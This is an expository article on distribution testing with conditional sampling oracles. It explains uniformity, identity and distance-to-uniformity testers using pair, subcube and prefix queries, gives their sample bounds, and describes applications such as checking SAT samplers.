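# Conditional sampling in distribution testing, and what it shows about the power of chosen queries

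## Ordinary samples, conditional samples and the testing problem

Distribution testing studies how many observations an algorithm needs to decide whether an unknown probability distribution has some property, such as whether a lottery machine gives every ball the same chance. Batu and colleagues introduced the subject to computer science in 2000. Statisticians were already testing hypotheses about distributions, but they mostly focused on the limit where samples outnumber the possible outcomes, as Canonne explains in *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (2020). Distribution testers study cases with so many possible outcomes that most never appear in the data.

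In the original setting, called ordinary sampling, an algorithm receives independent draws from the unknown distribution and has no control over them. A conditional sampling oracle lets the algorithm name a set of outcomes and receive a draw from the distribution restricted to that set. For several problems, this cuts the number of draws needed from a power of the number of outcomes to a constant.

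D is the unknown distribution, N is the number of possible outcomes (the domain size), D(i) is the probability of element i, and D(S) is the total probability of a set S. When the outcomes are binary strings of length n, N = 2ⁿ, so even short strings give a very large domain. Up to constant factors, O(f) denotes an upper bound of f, Ω(f) a lower bound, and Θ(f) both. A tilde, as in Õ(f), means that logarithmic factors are also ignored.

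### Distance, testers and four problems

The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is total variation distance:

d(D, D′) = ½ Σᵢ |D(i) − D′(i)|

This distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one event. For example, let D be uniform on N elements and D′ be uniform on half of them. D gives every element probability 1/N, while D′ gives 2/N to those in its half and 0 to the rest. Each element's probability therefore differs by 1/N, so the differences sum to 1 and the distance is 1/2. A draw lands in that half with probability 1 under D′ and 1/2 under D, and no event has a larger gap.

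A distribution is ε-far from a property if it lies at distance at least ε from every distribution that has the property. A tester is a randomised algorithm that accepts any distribution that has the property and rejects any distribution that is ε-far from it, in each case with probability at least 2/3. Either answer counts as correct for a distribution that lacks the property but comes within ε of it. Without this allowance, no finite number of draws would be enough to test a property such as uniformity, since a distribution can deviate from uniform by an arbitrarily small amount. The figure 2/3 is arbitrary, because repeating the test and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error to δ and increases the number of draws by a factor of log(1/δ). Testers are judged here by the number of draws they need, and almost all the lower bounds hold even for algorithms with unlimited computing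 time.

Uniformity testing means deciding whether D is the uniform distribution on the N elements or ε-far from it. Identity testing generalises this to any known distribution D*. The algorithm is given a complete description of D* and must decide whether D equals D* or is ε-far from it. In equivalence testing, which Canonne calls closeness testing, both distributions are unknown and the algorithm draws samples from each. There are also two estimation problems. One is to estimate the support size, which is the number of outcomes with non-zero probability, and the other is to estimate how far D is from uniform, to within ±ε.

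### Why ordinary samples are expensive

The main lower bound comes from the example of the favoured half. Suppose an adversary either leaves D uniform on all N elements or makes it uniform on a randomly chosen half of them. The two cases are at distance 1/2, which is large, so a uniformity tester has to tell them apart.

Suppose the tester takes m = √N/10 draws. Two given draws coincide with probability 1/N in the uniform case and 2/N in the other. There are about m²/2 pairs of draws, so the expected number of coincidences is about 1/200 in the first case and 1/100 in the second. At least 99 times in 100, all the draws are different. A list of m different elements gives no hint of which case holds, because the adversary picked the half at random and so every such list is equally likely either way. However the tester processes the draws, its probability of accepting can therefore differ between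 the cases by about 0.01 at most, whereas the definition of a tester requires a difference of at least 1/3. Uniformity testing therefore takes at least on the order of √N draws, for the same reason as in the birthday paradox, where a surprisingly small group of people probably contains two with the same birthday.

Repeats also supply the natural test. The chance that two draws coincide is Σᵢ D(i)², which equals 1/N for the uniform distribution. For a distribution that is ε-far from uniform, it is at least (1 + 4ε²)/N, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So the algorithm counts coincidences among m draws and rejects if there are too many. Under uniformity, the expected count is about μ = m²/(2N), with random fluctuations of about √μ, and the algorithm has to detect an excess of 4ε²μ. The excess is larger than the fluctuations once √μ exceeds about 1/(4ε²), which happens when m is of order √N/ε².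 This heuristic ignores the larger fluctuations that some non-uniform distributions produce, but it gives the right answer. Goldreich and Ron's original analysis of the collision count gave √N/ε⁴. Paninski reached √N/ε² for most values of ε by counting the elements that appear exactly once. Diakonikolas and colleagues later showed that the plain collision count is also optimal.

Paninski also proved the matching lower bound, using a subtler construction. He groups the elements into pairs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which member gets probability (1 + 2ε)/N and which gets (1 − 2ε)/N. Every distribution made this way is exactly ε-far from uniform, but no tester can reliably distinguish a random one from uniform with fewer than about √N/ε² draws. Uniformity testing therefore takes Θ(√N/ε²) draws.

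Identity testing also takes Θ(√N/ε²) samples, even though D* can be any distribution. Equivalence testing takes Θ(max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²)) samples, where the first term is larger when ε exceeds N^(−1/4). In the hard cases, the two unknown distributions give the same probabilities to roughly N^(2/3) fairly heavy elements and put the rest of their weight on disjoint sets of light ones. Equivalence testing is harder because nearly all the repeated samples come from the heavy elements, where the distributions don't differ. An identity tester can allow for this because the heavy elements of D* are known in advance.

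The estimation problems require many more samples. Canonne reports a lower bound of Ω(N/log N) draws, due to Valiant and Valiant, for telling a distribution close to uniform from one at distance nearly 1/2, whereas √N draws suffice when the first distribution is exactly uniform. A tester for exact uniformity can reject on any statistically solid deviation, but a tester that must allow small deviations has to measure how large the deviation is. The distance from uniformity doesn't depend on the names of the elements, so all the useful information in a sample lies in how many elements appear once, how many twice, and so on. Valiant and Valiant constructed two distributions, one near uniform on the whole domain and one near uniform on half of it, for which these counts are almost the same. An algorithm achieves the lower bound, so N/log N is the true order for constant accuracy.

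Estimating support size also takes about N/log N samples, under a promise that every non-zero probability is at least 1/N. Without this promise, a distribution could have any number of outcomes too improbable to appear in any realistic sample. An algorithm can learn the entire distribution to within ε from N/ε² ordinary samples, so the best algorithms for these two problems save little more than a factor of log N.

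| Problem | Ordinary draws | Order of magnitude for N = 10¹², ignoring ε and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Θ(√N/ε²) | 10⁶ |
| Identity to a known distribution | Θ(√N/ε²) | 10⁶ |
| Equivalence of two unknown distributions | Θ(max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²)) | 10⁸ |
| Support size; distance to uniformity | about N/log N | a few times 10¹⁰ |

All of these are sublinear in N and manageable for a domain of a million elements, but they are impractical for long strings. There are N = 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a polynomial in N is exponential in n. Adar (2025), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, gives this as the reason for strengthening the model. For strings of 100 bits, √N is 2⁵⁰, so even the easiest problem in the table takes about 10¹⁵ draws.

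### Letting the algorithm choose a set

Two groups proposed the same remedy independently. One was Chakraborty, Fischer, Goldhirsh and Matsliah, who presented a first version at a conference in 2013; the full paper is Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2018), *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing*. The other paper is Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2015), *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*. In both, the algorithm submits a set S of its choice, and the oracle returns an element i of S with probability

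D_S(i) = D(i)/D(S),

independently of all earlier calls. Choosing the whole domain as S gives back an ordinary draw.

Conditioning on S preserves the ratios between the probabilities of its elements and gives everything outside S probability zero. Two elements of probability around 1/N would almost never appear in an ordinary sample. Conditioned on the pair, every call returns one of them, and a few calls are enough to tell whether one is much likelier than the other. Conditional sampling also lets an algorithm be adaptive, choosing each set based on earlier answers. With ordinary samples, an algorithm can decide only when to stop, so every algorithm is in effect non-adaptive.

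The formula for D_S fails when D(S) = 0. In the model of Canonne and colleagues, the oracle and the algorithm then both output "failure" and stop. In that of Chakraborty and colleagues, the oracle returns a uniformly random member of S, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Adar leaves the behaviour undefined, except that the answer must belong to S. An adaptive algorithm can usually avoid this problem by including in each new set an element it has already drawn, which guarantees D(S) > 0. A non-adaptive algorithm can't do this because it fixes its sets in advance. If D puts all its weight on one unknown element, almost any small set chosen this way will miss it, and under the failure rule the run ends. Canonne notes in his survey that the failure rule therefore keeps non-adaptive testers from using the oracle's extra power at all, and Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to study such testers.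 The drawback of their rule is that a query on a set with zero probability gives the same answers as it would if D were uniform.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe three settings in which such queries could be made. The first is a lottery machine. If each ball's chance of being drawn depends only on its own physical characteristics, then loading the machine with a subset of the balls and running it gives a conditional sample. Real lotteries have too few balls for the reduction in samples to matter much, but the example is valid. The second is an asymmetric communication link, in which a spacecraft holds a large body of data but can send very little, while the ground station can send a great deal. The ground station transmits a description of S, the spacecraft picks out a matching record, and the aim is to minimise the number of records sent back. The third is political polling, in which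 pollsters divide the population into groups by common traits and question each group separately. Canonne and colleagues also cite this practice, under its statistical name, stratified sampling. They add the example of a scientist who grows bacteria or yeast under conditions that only cells with certain characteristics survive. For queries on two elements, they imagine a human expert who judges which of two outcomes is more likely.

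These settings differ in how freely the experimenter can choose a condition. A pollster can condition on age or region, and a biologist on resistance to heat, but neither can condition on an arbitrary list of individuals. Canonne and colleagues describe the model as only "a reasonable first approximation" of such experiments. Queries can also be long, since an arbitrary subset takes N bits to describe. Chakraborty and colleagues answer that many of their adaptive algorithms need only very small sets or simple intervals, which take on the order of log N bits, though their non-adaptive algorithms do use large random sets.

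### Imitating a conditional query

A tester with ordinary samples can produce a conditional sample by rejection sampling, drawing from D until a sample lands in S. That sample has exactly the distribution D_S. Each draw lands in S with probability D(S), so the expected number of draws is 1/D(S). *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives the same rate for text generation under a constraint.

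When a set S has large probability under D, simulating conditional samples from it takes few ordinary draws per sample. *Instance-optimal estimation of L2-norm* (2026) gives a precise bound. If D(S) > 1/2, then with probability at least 1 − η, a total of 4(i + ⌈12 log(1/η)⌉) ordinary draws is enough to serve the first i requests, for all i simultaneously.

Simulating a conditional sample with ordinary draws is impractical when D(S) is small. Suppose D is uniform on strings of n bits and S contains the strings that begin with k given bits. Then D(S) = 2^(−k), and one conditional sample takes 2^k ordinary draws on average, which is about a thousand for ten bits and about 10¹⁸ for sixty. If D is uniform on N elements, simulating a query on two of them takes N/2 draws on average, far more than the roughly √N needed to test uniformity with ordinary samples. Conditional queries are therefore a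 real addition to ordinary sampling, but they save work only when something can answer them with less work than 1/D(S) ordinary draws. The spacecraft can do this because reading its own data takes almost no resources and only transmission takes many.

### Pairs, intervals, subcubes and prefixes

Few settings allow conditioning on arbitrary sets, so much of the literature restricts the queries. Four-bit strings, which can also be read as the numbers 0 to 15, are enough to illustrate the main kinds of restricted query.

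- A pair query conditions on two elements, such as 0000 and 1011.
- An interval query conditions on all the elements between two endpoints of an ordered domain, such as 0101 to 1001.
- A subcube query restricts some coordinates to chosen symbols and leaves the others free, as in "first bit 1, last bit 0".
- A prefix query conditions on all the strings with a given beginning, such as those that start with 10.

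The first two come from Canonne and colleagues, whose algorithms may also take ordinary draws. Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty's *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017) gives the general definition of the third. Prefix queries are the weakest of the three kinds that suit long strings, because every prefix set is both a subcube and, in numerical order, an interval. An algorithm that needs only prefix queries will therefore run with either of the other two. Two arbitrary strings almost never form a prefix set, because they would have to differ only in the last bit. One can still estimate the probability of a single string with prefix queries, and Adar puts the number needed at the order of n²/ε².

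Prefix queries also have an everyday counterpart in prompting a language model. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) defines an autoregressive language model as one that gives, for every text so far, the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole, so the model is a distribution over strings. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) fix the length of the strings at T and define a conditional query, in which the user supplies the first t tokens and receives the remaining T − t, drawn from the model's distribution given that beginning. This is a prefix query over tokens instead of bits. They took the definition from *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023), where Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tied it explicitly to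 distribution testing and remarked that asking human annotators to complete a prompt amounts to the same thing.

The correspondence is exact only if the service feeds the user's text to the model unchanged and samples from the model's own probabilities. A chat service that treats the text as a question returns a reply rather than a continuation. Sets of probability zero cause less trouble here than in the general model. Kakade and colleagues define the distribution through its conditional probabilities, so the probabilities of each continuation are defined even after an impossible beginning.

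The model generates text from left to right, so a user can condition on a sixty-token prefix with one query, however improbable the prefix is. Only conditions on the beginning of the text are this easy. For example, the set S of texts that end with a given word is not a prefix set. The simplest exact way to sample from S is still to generate whole texts and discard those that fail the condition, which takes 1/D(S) texts on average for each one kept.

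## Testing uniformity by comparing pairs

Detecting the favoured half takes about √N ordinary draws but only a few dozen pair queries. Suppose again that D is uniform on an unknown half of the domain. The algorithm draws x from D, so x lies in the half, and picks y uniformly from the whole domain. Picking y takes no query, because the list of outcomes is given and only their probabilities are unknown. With probability 1/2, y falls outside the half and has probability zero. The algorithm then queries the pair {x, y} ten times. If y has probability zero, every answer is x. If D were uniform on the whole domain, each answer would be x or y with equal chance, and ten x's in a row would occur with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

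The remaining risk is that y lies inside the half, where it is as likely as x and the answers look like fair coin tosses. With five independent choices of y, the chance that all of them land inside is 1/32. So an algorithm that rejects when any of the five pairs returns x ten times out of ten detects the favoured half about 97% of the time. It wrongly rejects the uniform distribution less than 0.5% of the time, ignoring the tiny chance that y coincides with x. An ordinary tester has to wait for outcomes to repeat, but pair queries can compare the same two outcomes repeatedly. The whole test therefore takes one ordinary draw and fifty pair queries, whether there are a million outcomes or 2¹⁰⁰.

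### Where the heavy and light elements are

Every distribution that is ε-far from uniform has the same kind of contrast as the favoured half, though usually a weaker one. Some elements have probability above 1/N and others have probability below it. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the total excess above 1/N equals the total deficit below it. Both equal the total variation distance from uniform, so each is at least ε.

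Call an element noticeably heavy if its probability is at least (1 + ε/4)/N. Elements above 1/N that are not noticeably heavy have an excess of less than ε/(4N) each, and there are at most N of them, so together they account for at most ε/4 of the excess. The noticeably heavy elements account for the remaining 3ε/4 or more, so a draw from D lands on one of them with probability at least 3ε/4. The same argument works for noticeably light elements, those with probability below (1 − ε/4)/N. They account for a deficit of at least 3ε/4, and each has a deficit of at most 1/N, so there are at least 3εN/4 of them. A uniform pick therefore lands on one with probability at least 3ε/4. Canonne and colleagues state both bounds with ε/4, which is enough for their purposes.

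The algorithm needs to choose elements both by drawing from D and by picking uniformly from the domain. If D gives a single element probability ε and spreads the rest evenly, uniform picks will almost never find that element, but draws from D will find it after about 1/ε tries. If D instead gives probability zero to a fraction ε of the domain, draws from D will never return those elements, but uniform picks will find one after about 1/ε tries.

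### The Compare procedure

Canonne and colleagues use a procedure named Compare to measure how much more probable a heavy element is than a light one. It takes two disjoint sets X and Y, an accuracy η, a limit K ≥ 1 on the ratios it must estimate, and an allowed failure probability δ.

1. Make on the order of K·log(1/δ)/η² conditional queries on the union of X and Y, and let μ be the fraction of answers that fall in Y.
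2. If μ is below 2/(3(K + 1)), return Low.
3. If 1 − μ is below the same threshold, return High.
4. Otherwise, return the ratio ρ = μ/(1 − μ), which estimates D(Y)/D(X).

If X and Y contain one element each, every query is a pair query. With probability at least 1 − δ, Compare returns a number within a factor 1 ± η of the true ratio D(Y)/D(X), except that it may instead return High when the ratio is above K or Low when the ratio is below 1/K. The guarantee allows either kind of output outside these limits because sampling noise determines which one Compare returns when the ratio is just past a limit, and both are correct there.

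The number of queries depends on how often the rarer side appears. If Y is K times as heavy as X, an average of one answer in K + 1 comes from X, and measuring a frequency to within a relative error of η takes about 1/η² appearances of the rarer side. This requires about K/η² queries, multiplied by log(1/δ) to reach confidence 1 − δ. For two elements whose probabilities differ by 10%, the heavier one makes up 52.4% of the answers instead of 50%, and it takes about 1,800 queries for this shift to reach twice the standard deviation of the noise. If one element is twice as likely as the other, 36 queries meet the same criterion. These counts stay the same however small the two probabilities are.

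### From 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε²

Compare gives a uniformity tester. The tester draws on the order of 1/ε elements from D, picks on the order of 1/ε elements uniformly, and compares every element of the first list with every element of the second to an accuracy of order ε. It rejects if any estimated ratio differs noticeably from 1. If D is ε-far from uniform, the first list probably contains a noticeably heavy element and the second a noticeably light one, with the heavy element more than 1 + ε/2 times as probable as the light one. If D is uniform, all the true ratios are 1, and a small enough δ makes it likely that every comparison is accurate. There are about 1/ε² pairs, each needing about 1/ε² queries, so the total is Õ(1/ε⁴).

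The pair tester makes about 1/ε⁴ queries regardless of N, but it isn't always better than collision counting, which takes about √N/ε² ordinary samples. With N = 10⁶ and ε = 0.01, the pair tester needs about 10⁸ queries and collision counting about 10⁷ samples, ignoring constants. The pair tester needs fewer only when N exceeds about 1/ε⁴.

The simple tester uses more queries than it needs because it covers two bad cases that can't both hold for the same distribution. It draws enough elements for the case where a few very heavy ones account for all the deviation, and it compares them precisely enough for the case where the deviation is spread thinly over the whole domain. If the heavy elements are heavier than 1/N by a fraction g, they must hold total probability of at least about ε/g to make up an excess of ε. Finding one therefore takes about g/ε draws, and recognising it takes about 1/g²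 queries. The numbers for ε = 0.01, without constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Excess g of the heavy elements | Draws to find one | Queries to recognise it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4% | 4 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Which row applies isn't known in advance, so the refined tester tries about log(1/ε) values of g, doubling g each time. Each doubling halves the product, so the products add up to less than twice the first one, which is 1/ε².

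In the table, each candidate is compared with only a few other elements, whereas the simple tester compares it with about 1/ε of them. Canonne and colleagues remove this factor by using a fixed reference sample, a constant number of elements picked uniformly at the start. If at least half of the domain has probability below 1/N, the sample almost certainly contains such an element, and comparing a noticeably heavy element with it reveals the difference. Otherwise, more than half of the domain has probability 1/N or above, so the sample almost certainly contains one of those elements, which can be used to detect a noticeably light element. The algorithm makes both kinds of comparison, so it works in either case. The deviation may also be divided among several scales, but one of them must hold at least a 1/log(1/ε) share of it. This adds another logarithmic factor, bringing the final count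 to O(log²(1/ε)/ε²).

Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues independently found another constant-query tester. It puts draws from D and uniformly chosen elements together in one small set, then repeatedly conditions on the whole set. If D is far from uniform, the set probably contains both heavy and light elements, so the conditional distribution on it is noticeably uneven, and the set is small enough for an ordinary tester to detect this. The set has on the order of 1/ε elements. Canonne and colleagues estimate the total at roughly 1/ε⁴ queries, though the original paper gives only a polynomial bound in 1/ε. Both testers choose their sets after seeing some draws, and Chakraborty and colleagues prove that no tester that fixes its sets in advance can test uniformity with a constant number of queries.

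### Why larger sets don't help

Canonne and colleagues show that even a tester that uses large, carefully chosen sets needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. They do this by comparing the problem to detecting a biased coin. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + 4ε is known to take on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

Consider the distribution that gives (1 + 2ε)/N to each element in the first half of the domain and (1 − 2ε)/N to each element in the second half. It is exactly ε-far from uniform. Suppose an algorithm queries a set S. Under both this distribution and the uniform one, elements of S in the same half are equally likely to be returned, so the only informative part of the answer is which half it comes from. If S contains equally many elements of both halves, the answer falls in the second half with probability 1/2 under uniformity and 1/2 − ε under the alternative.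 For an unbalanced S, this probability never changes by much more than ε, so each answer carries about as much information as one toss of a slightly biased coin.

To prove this rigorously, Canonne and colleagues turn any tester that makes q queries into a program that tells a fair coin from a biased one using q tosses. The program uses the tosses to simulate the oracle. For each query set S, it uses one toss and some extra randomness to decide which half the answer comes from, then picks a uniformly random element of S in that half. They choose the probabilities for the extra randomness so that the answers exactly match those from the uniform distribution if the coin is fair, and those from the ε-far distribution if it is biased. The program can therefore use the tester's verdict to tell the coins apart. This takes at least order 1/ε² tosses, so q must be at least of that order. The argument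 works for adaptive testers and arbitrary query sets, and even for testers that know in advance which half the adversary has favoured.

For testing uniformity, conditioning on pairs is as powerful as conditioning on arbitrary sets, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing the conditioning set removes the factor √N from the ordinary bound of √N/ε², leaving 1/ε².

### Pair queries in practice

Software testers already use this method to check samplers, programs that generate random solutions of a logical formula and should return every solution equally often. A formula may have far too many solutions for a tester to wait for the same one to appear twice. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) credits Chakraborty and Meel with the first practically efficient checker that has a proof of correctness, Barbarik. To query a pair of solutions, Barbarik uses a construction named Kernel to modify the formula so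 that every remaining solution agrees with one of the two on the original variables. It then runs the sampler on the modified formula.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Barbarik accepts a sampler that is close to uniform and rejects one that is far from uniform. The guarantee of rejection holds only if the sampler is "subquery consistent", meaning that it returns the two solutions in the same proportion on the modified formula as on the original. Samplers are not guaranteed to have this property, and one whose bias disappears on the modified formula would pass the test. Chakraborty and Meel assumed that many samplers in use are consistent, and offered as evidence that Barbarik had rejected several of them. The rejections reasonably support the assumption for those samplers, but they are little evidence that it holds for the samplers that passed, which are the ones a user would rely on.

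A later version, Barbarik3, compares a sampler with a target distribution that need not be uniform. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) took its target from WAPS, which computes exact probabilities, and tested two samplers: wUnigen3, which has a quality guarantee, and wSTS, which is much faster but has no guarantee. Barbarik3 again used the Kernel construction for pair queries. The experiments set the closeness parameter to 0.05 and the farness parameter to 0.9, so the guarantee of rejection covers only samplers that are very far from the target.

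Databases offer more direct access. *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (Narayanan, 2020) gives the example of BlinkDB, which answers questions about very large tables approximately, using random samples of the rows that meet a user's condition. A pair query then corresponds to the condition that an attribute takes one of two given values.

### Estimating the distance to uniformity

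No real sampler or lottery machine is exactly uniform, so it is often more useful to estimate how far D is from uniform, to within ε. This task, called tolerant uniformity testing, takes about N/log N ordinary draws.

The distance can be written as an average over the domain:

d(D, U) = (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − N·D(i)),

where U is the uniform distribution. Every term lies between 0 and 1. If an algorithm could look up D(i), it could pick about 1/ε² elements at random and average their terms. Pair queries yield only ratios, however, so the algorithm first needs a reference point, an element x whose own probability it knows accurately. It can then compare any other element with x and multiply.

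Canonne and colleagues use the elements with probability similar to x's as a reference point. Let w be the total probability of all elements whose probability is within a small factor of D(x), and let u be the fraction of the domain that they make up. These uN elements have nearly equal probabilities that sum to w, so each of them, including x, has probability about w/(uN). The algorithm estimates w by drawing from D and comparing each draw with x, and it estimates u by doing the same with uniform picks. When x is in the favoured half, every draw from D has the same probability as x, and so do half of the uniform picks, so w = 1, u = 1/2, and D(x) = 2/N.

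Elements at the edge of the neighbourhood are difficult because telling whether they are just inside or just outside would take a huge number of queries. The algorithm therefore chooses the width of the neighbourhood at random from a range, so that the strip around the edge probably holds little weight. It has to divide the range very finely and compare elements to an accuracy of about ε⁶, which takes about 1/ε¹² queries per comparison. The whole procedure takes Õ(1/ε²⁰) queries, nearly all of them to find the reference point. If there is no suitable reference point, almost all of D's weight is on a tiny part of the domain, and the algorithm can safely report a distance of 1.

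This bound does not depend on N, but it has little practical value. At ε = 0.1 it is about 10²⁰ queries, ignoring constants, while ordinary sampling takes only a few times 10¹² draws for a domain of 10¹² elements. Narayanan reduced the bound to Õ(1/ε²), still using only pair queries and ordinary draws.

The main change is that no single measurement has to be accurate. Narayanan begins with the same neighbourhood idea but compares elements only to within 1% and estimates D(x) only to within 10%. This step takes Õ(1/ε²) queries, and in the typical case it finds an x whose probability is within a factor of about two of 1/N. Comparing any other element with x then takes on the order of log(1/ε) queries, and the result is used to class that element as clearly heavier than 1/N, clearly lighter, or near it.

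The total excess of the clearly heavier elements over uniform can be estimated without estimating each element separately. It equals the probability that a draw from D lands among them minus the probability that a uniform pick does, and about 1/ε² classified samples from each distribution are enough to estimate both probabilities to within ε. The same holds for the clearly lighter elements with the signs reversed. Only the elements with probability near 1/N remain, and Narayanan reduces the number of queries for them in two further ways.

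Pair queries can estimate the ratio of two probabilities without bias, and very few are needed. The algorithm queries the pair {x, y} until x appears and counts how many times y appeared first. The expected count is D(y)/D(x). A single count is very noisy, but it takes only a few queries when the two probabilities are similar, and the noise averages out over many y's. When y is picked uniformly, D(y) averages 1/N, so the average count estimates 1/(N·D(x)). If every element has probability near 1/N, about 1/ε² picks with a constant number of queries for each give D(x) to within a factor of 1 ± ε. When the filter discards some elements, the algorithm corrects for them by measuring how often draws from D pass it. The earlier method used its enormous number of queries to estimate D(x).

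The distance formula uses |D(i) − 1/N|, so the algorithm must also determine whether D(i) is above or below 1/N for each element. This takes about 1/g² queries for an element that deviates from 1/N by a fraction g, so doing it for 1/ε² elements at g = ε would take 1/ε⁴ queries. But if the deviations are all about g, the terms in the average vary only by about g, and an average over (g/ε)² elements is accurate to within ε. The total is then about 1/ε² queries, whatever the value of g. With ε = 0.01, a deviation of 10% requires 100 elements with 100 queries each, and a deviation of 1% requires one element with 10,000 queries. Narayanan treats each scale of g separately, and since there are only about log(1/ε) scales, the total stays at Õ(1/ε²).

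The favoured half falls outside this typical case, because its elements have probability 2/N or 0 and none is close enough to 1/N to serve as the filter. For such distributions Narayanan uses another form of the distance:

1 − d(D, U) = Pr[D(y) ≥ 1/N for a uniform pick y] + Pr[D(z) < 1/N for a draw z from D].

If the rough step finds no element with probability near 1/N, then hardly any weight lies on elements whose probabilities fall between 1/N and those of the closest reference elements above and below it. Coarse comparisons with those reference elements then place almost every y and z on the correct side of 1/N. In the favoured-half example, a uniformly chosen element has probability at least 1/N under D half of the time, and an element drawn from D never has probability below 1/N, so the sum and the distance are both 1/2.

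Estimating the distance from uniform to within ε is enough to tell whether D is uniform or more than 2ε away, so the coin-tossing lower bound applies here too. Narayanan's bound is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors. Tolerating small deviations takes many more ordinary samples, but it adds at most logarithmic factors to the number of queries when the algorithm can compare pairs.

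## Testing equality with a known or an unknown distribution

Pair queries work well for testing uniformity because under a uniform distribution they return either element of a pair with equal probability. In identity testing, the tester compares D with a known distribution D*. If the two are equal, queries on a pair {x, y} return x and y in the ratio D*(x)/D*(y), which can be arbitrarily large or small. If D* makes x a million times as probable as y, checking the ratio with the Compare procedure takes millions of queries, because y rarely appears.

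With ordinary samples, a tester can avoid the problem by splitting elements into copies. If every probability in D* is a multiple of 1/N, it replaces each element x with N·D*(x) copies, which makes all N copies equally likely under D*. It turns a draw from D into a draw of a copy by picking one of the element's copies at random. Splitting preserves the total variation distance between D and D*, so a uniformity tester applied to the copies is an identity tester. Narayanan notes that this method fails for conditional queries, because the only way to compare a copy of x with a copy of y is to query the pair {x, y}, which brings back the unequal ratio.

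### The cost of using only pairs

A distribution D* on ten groups of elements shows how much this matters. The first group has 1,000 elements, and each later group has 1,000 times as many as the one before, so the last has 10³⁰ and N is about 2¹⁰⁰. D* gives each group a total probability of 1/10, spread evenly within the group, so an element of one group is 1,000 times as probable as an element of the next. Suppose an adversary either sets D equal to D* or forms D by multiplying the probabilities in five randomly chosen groups by 1 + 2ε and those in the other five by 1 − 2ε. In the second case, D is at distance ε from D*.

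A pair query within one group returns each element with probability 1/2 in both cases. A pair query across neighbouring groups returns the lighter element about once in 1,000 queries, so measuring the ratio to within ε takes about 1,000/ε² queries, and pairs from groups further apart take many more. Ordinary draws are more useful because the tester knows which group each draw belongs to and only has to decide whether the ten groups are equally likely. This is uniformity testing on a domain of size ten, which takes on the order of √10/ε² draws.

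With m groups, the number of draws becomes √m/ε². The groups must grow by a factor K that is larger than the number of queries the tester makes, because otherwise pairs from neighbouring groups would become useful. A domain of N elements therefore has room for only about log N/log K groups. This explains the form of Narayanan's lower bound for identity testing with pair queries and ordinary draws, which is

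Ω( √(log N / log(log N/ε)) / ε² ).

Narayanan's algorithm matches this bound up to smaller logarithmic factors. It sorts the elements into about log(N/ε) groups so that probabilities under D* differ by at most a factor of two within each group. It then uses about √(log N)/ε² ordinary draws to check that each group has the right total probability. If the totals are right and D is still far from D*, the difference must lie inside the groups, where pair comparisons take few queries. The algorithm draws x from D, picks y uniformly from the same group, and compares the fraction of pair queries that return x with the fraction D* predicts. Narayanan proves that these fractions differ by order ε on average if D is ε-far from D*. The algorithm looks for differences of each size in turn, as the refined uniformity tester does. The pair comparisons take Õ(1/ε²) queries, and the whole algorithm takes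 Õ(√(log N)/ε²).

Canonne and colleagues had earlier shown that about log⁴N/ε⁴ pair queries are enough and that, for constant ε, roughly √(log N) are necessary. For strings of 100 bits, √(log N) is only ten, so using pairs instead of larger sets increases the number of queries by a modest factor even on a very large domain.

### Balancing an element against a set

With larger query sets, the number of queries no longer depends on N. In the example with ten groups, a query set can contain one element x from the third group and any 1,000 elements from the fourth. Under D*, these 1,000 elements together are as probable as x, so the query returns x half the time. If the adversary raised the third group's probability and lowered the fourth's, the query returns x with probability 1/2 + ε, and about 1/ε² queries detect the change. Two groups chosen at random have been changed in opposite directions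 more than half the time, so testing a few random pairs is enough, however many groups there are.

Canonne and colleagues used this comparison of a point with a subset of similar weight to test identity with Õ(1/ε⁴) queries. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues had independently found a tester that uses a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε and log* N, where log* N is the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to reach 1. It is at most 5 for any N up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, so this bound barely grows with N. Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling*, reduced the number of queries to Õ(1/ε²). This is optimal up to logarithmic factors, because uniformity testing, a special case of identity testing, needs on the order of 1/ε² queries.

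A geometric distribution shows how their tester works. Let D* give element 1 probability 1/2, element 2 probability 1/4, element 3 probability 1/8, and so on, with the last two elements equally probable so that the total is 1. Comparing element 3 with element 23 by pair queries would take millions of queries, since element 3 is about a million times as probable. But elements 4 to N together have probability exactly 1/8, the same as element 3, so a conditional query on {3, 4, …, N} should return element 3 half the time.

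Suppose D moves a probability of 0.1 from element 3 to the elements after it. Element 3 then has probability 0.025 and the later ones 0.225 in total, so the query returns element 3 only 10% of the time, and twenty queries are enough to detect the change. Recording only whether ordinary draws fall in {3, …, N} would not reveal it, because that set still has probability 0.25.

Suppose instead that D moves 0.1 from the whole of {3, …, N} to element 1, reducing the probability of every element in the set by 40%. Element 3 then has probability 0.075 and the later elements together have 0.075, so the conditional query still returns element 3 half the time. Ordinary draws do detect this change, because they land in {3, …, N} 15% of the time instead of 25%. A hundred draws make the gap fairly clear. Both changes put D at distance 0.1 from D*, but each test detects only one of them.

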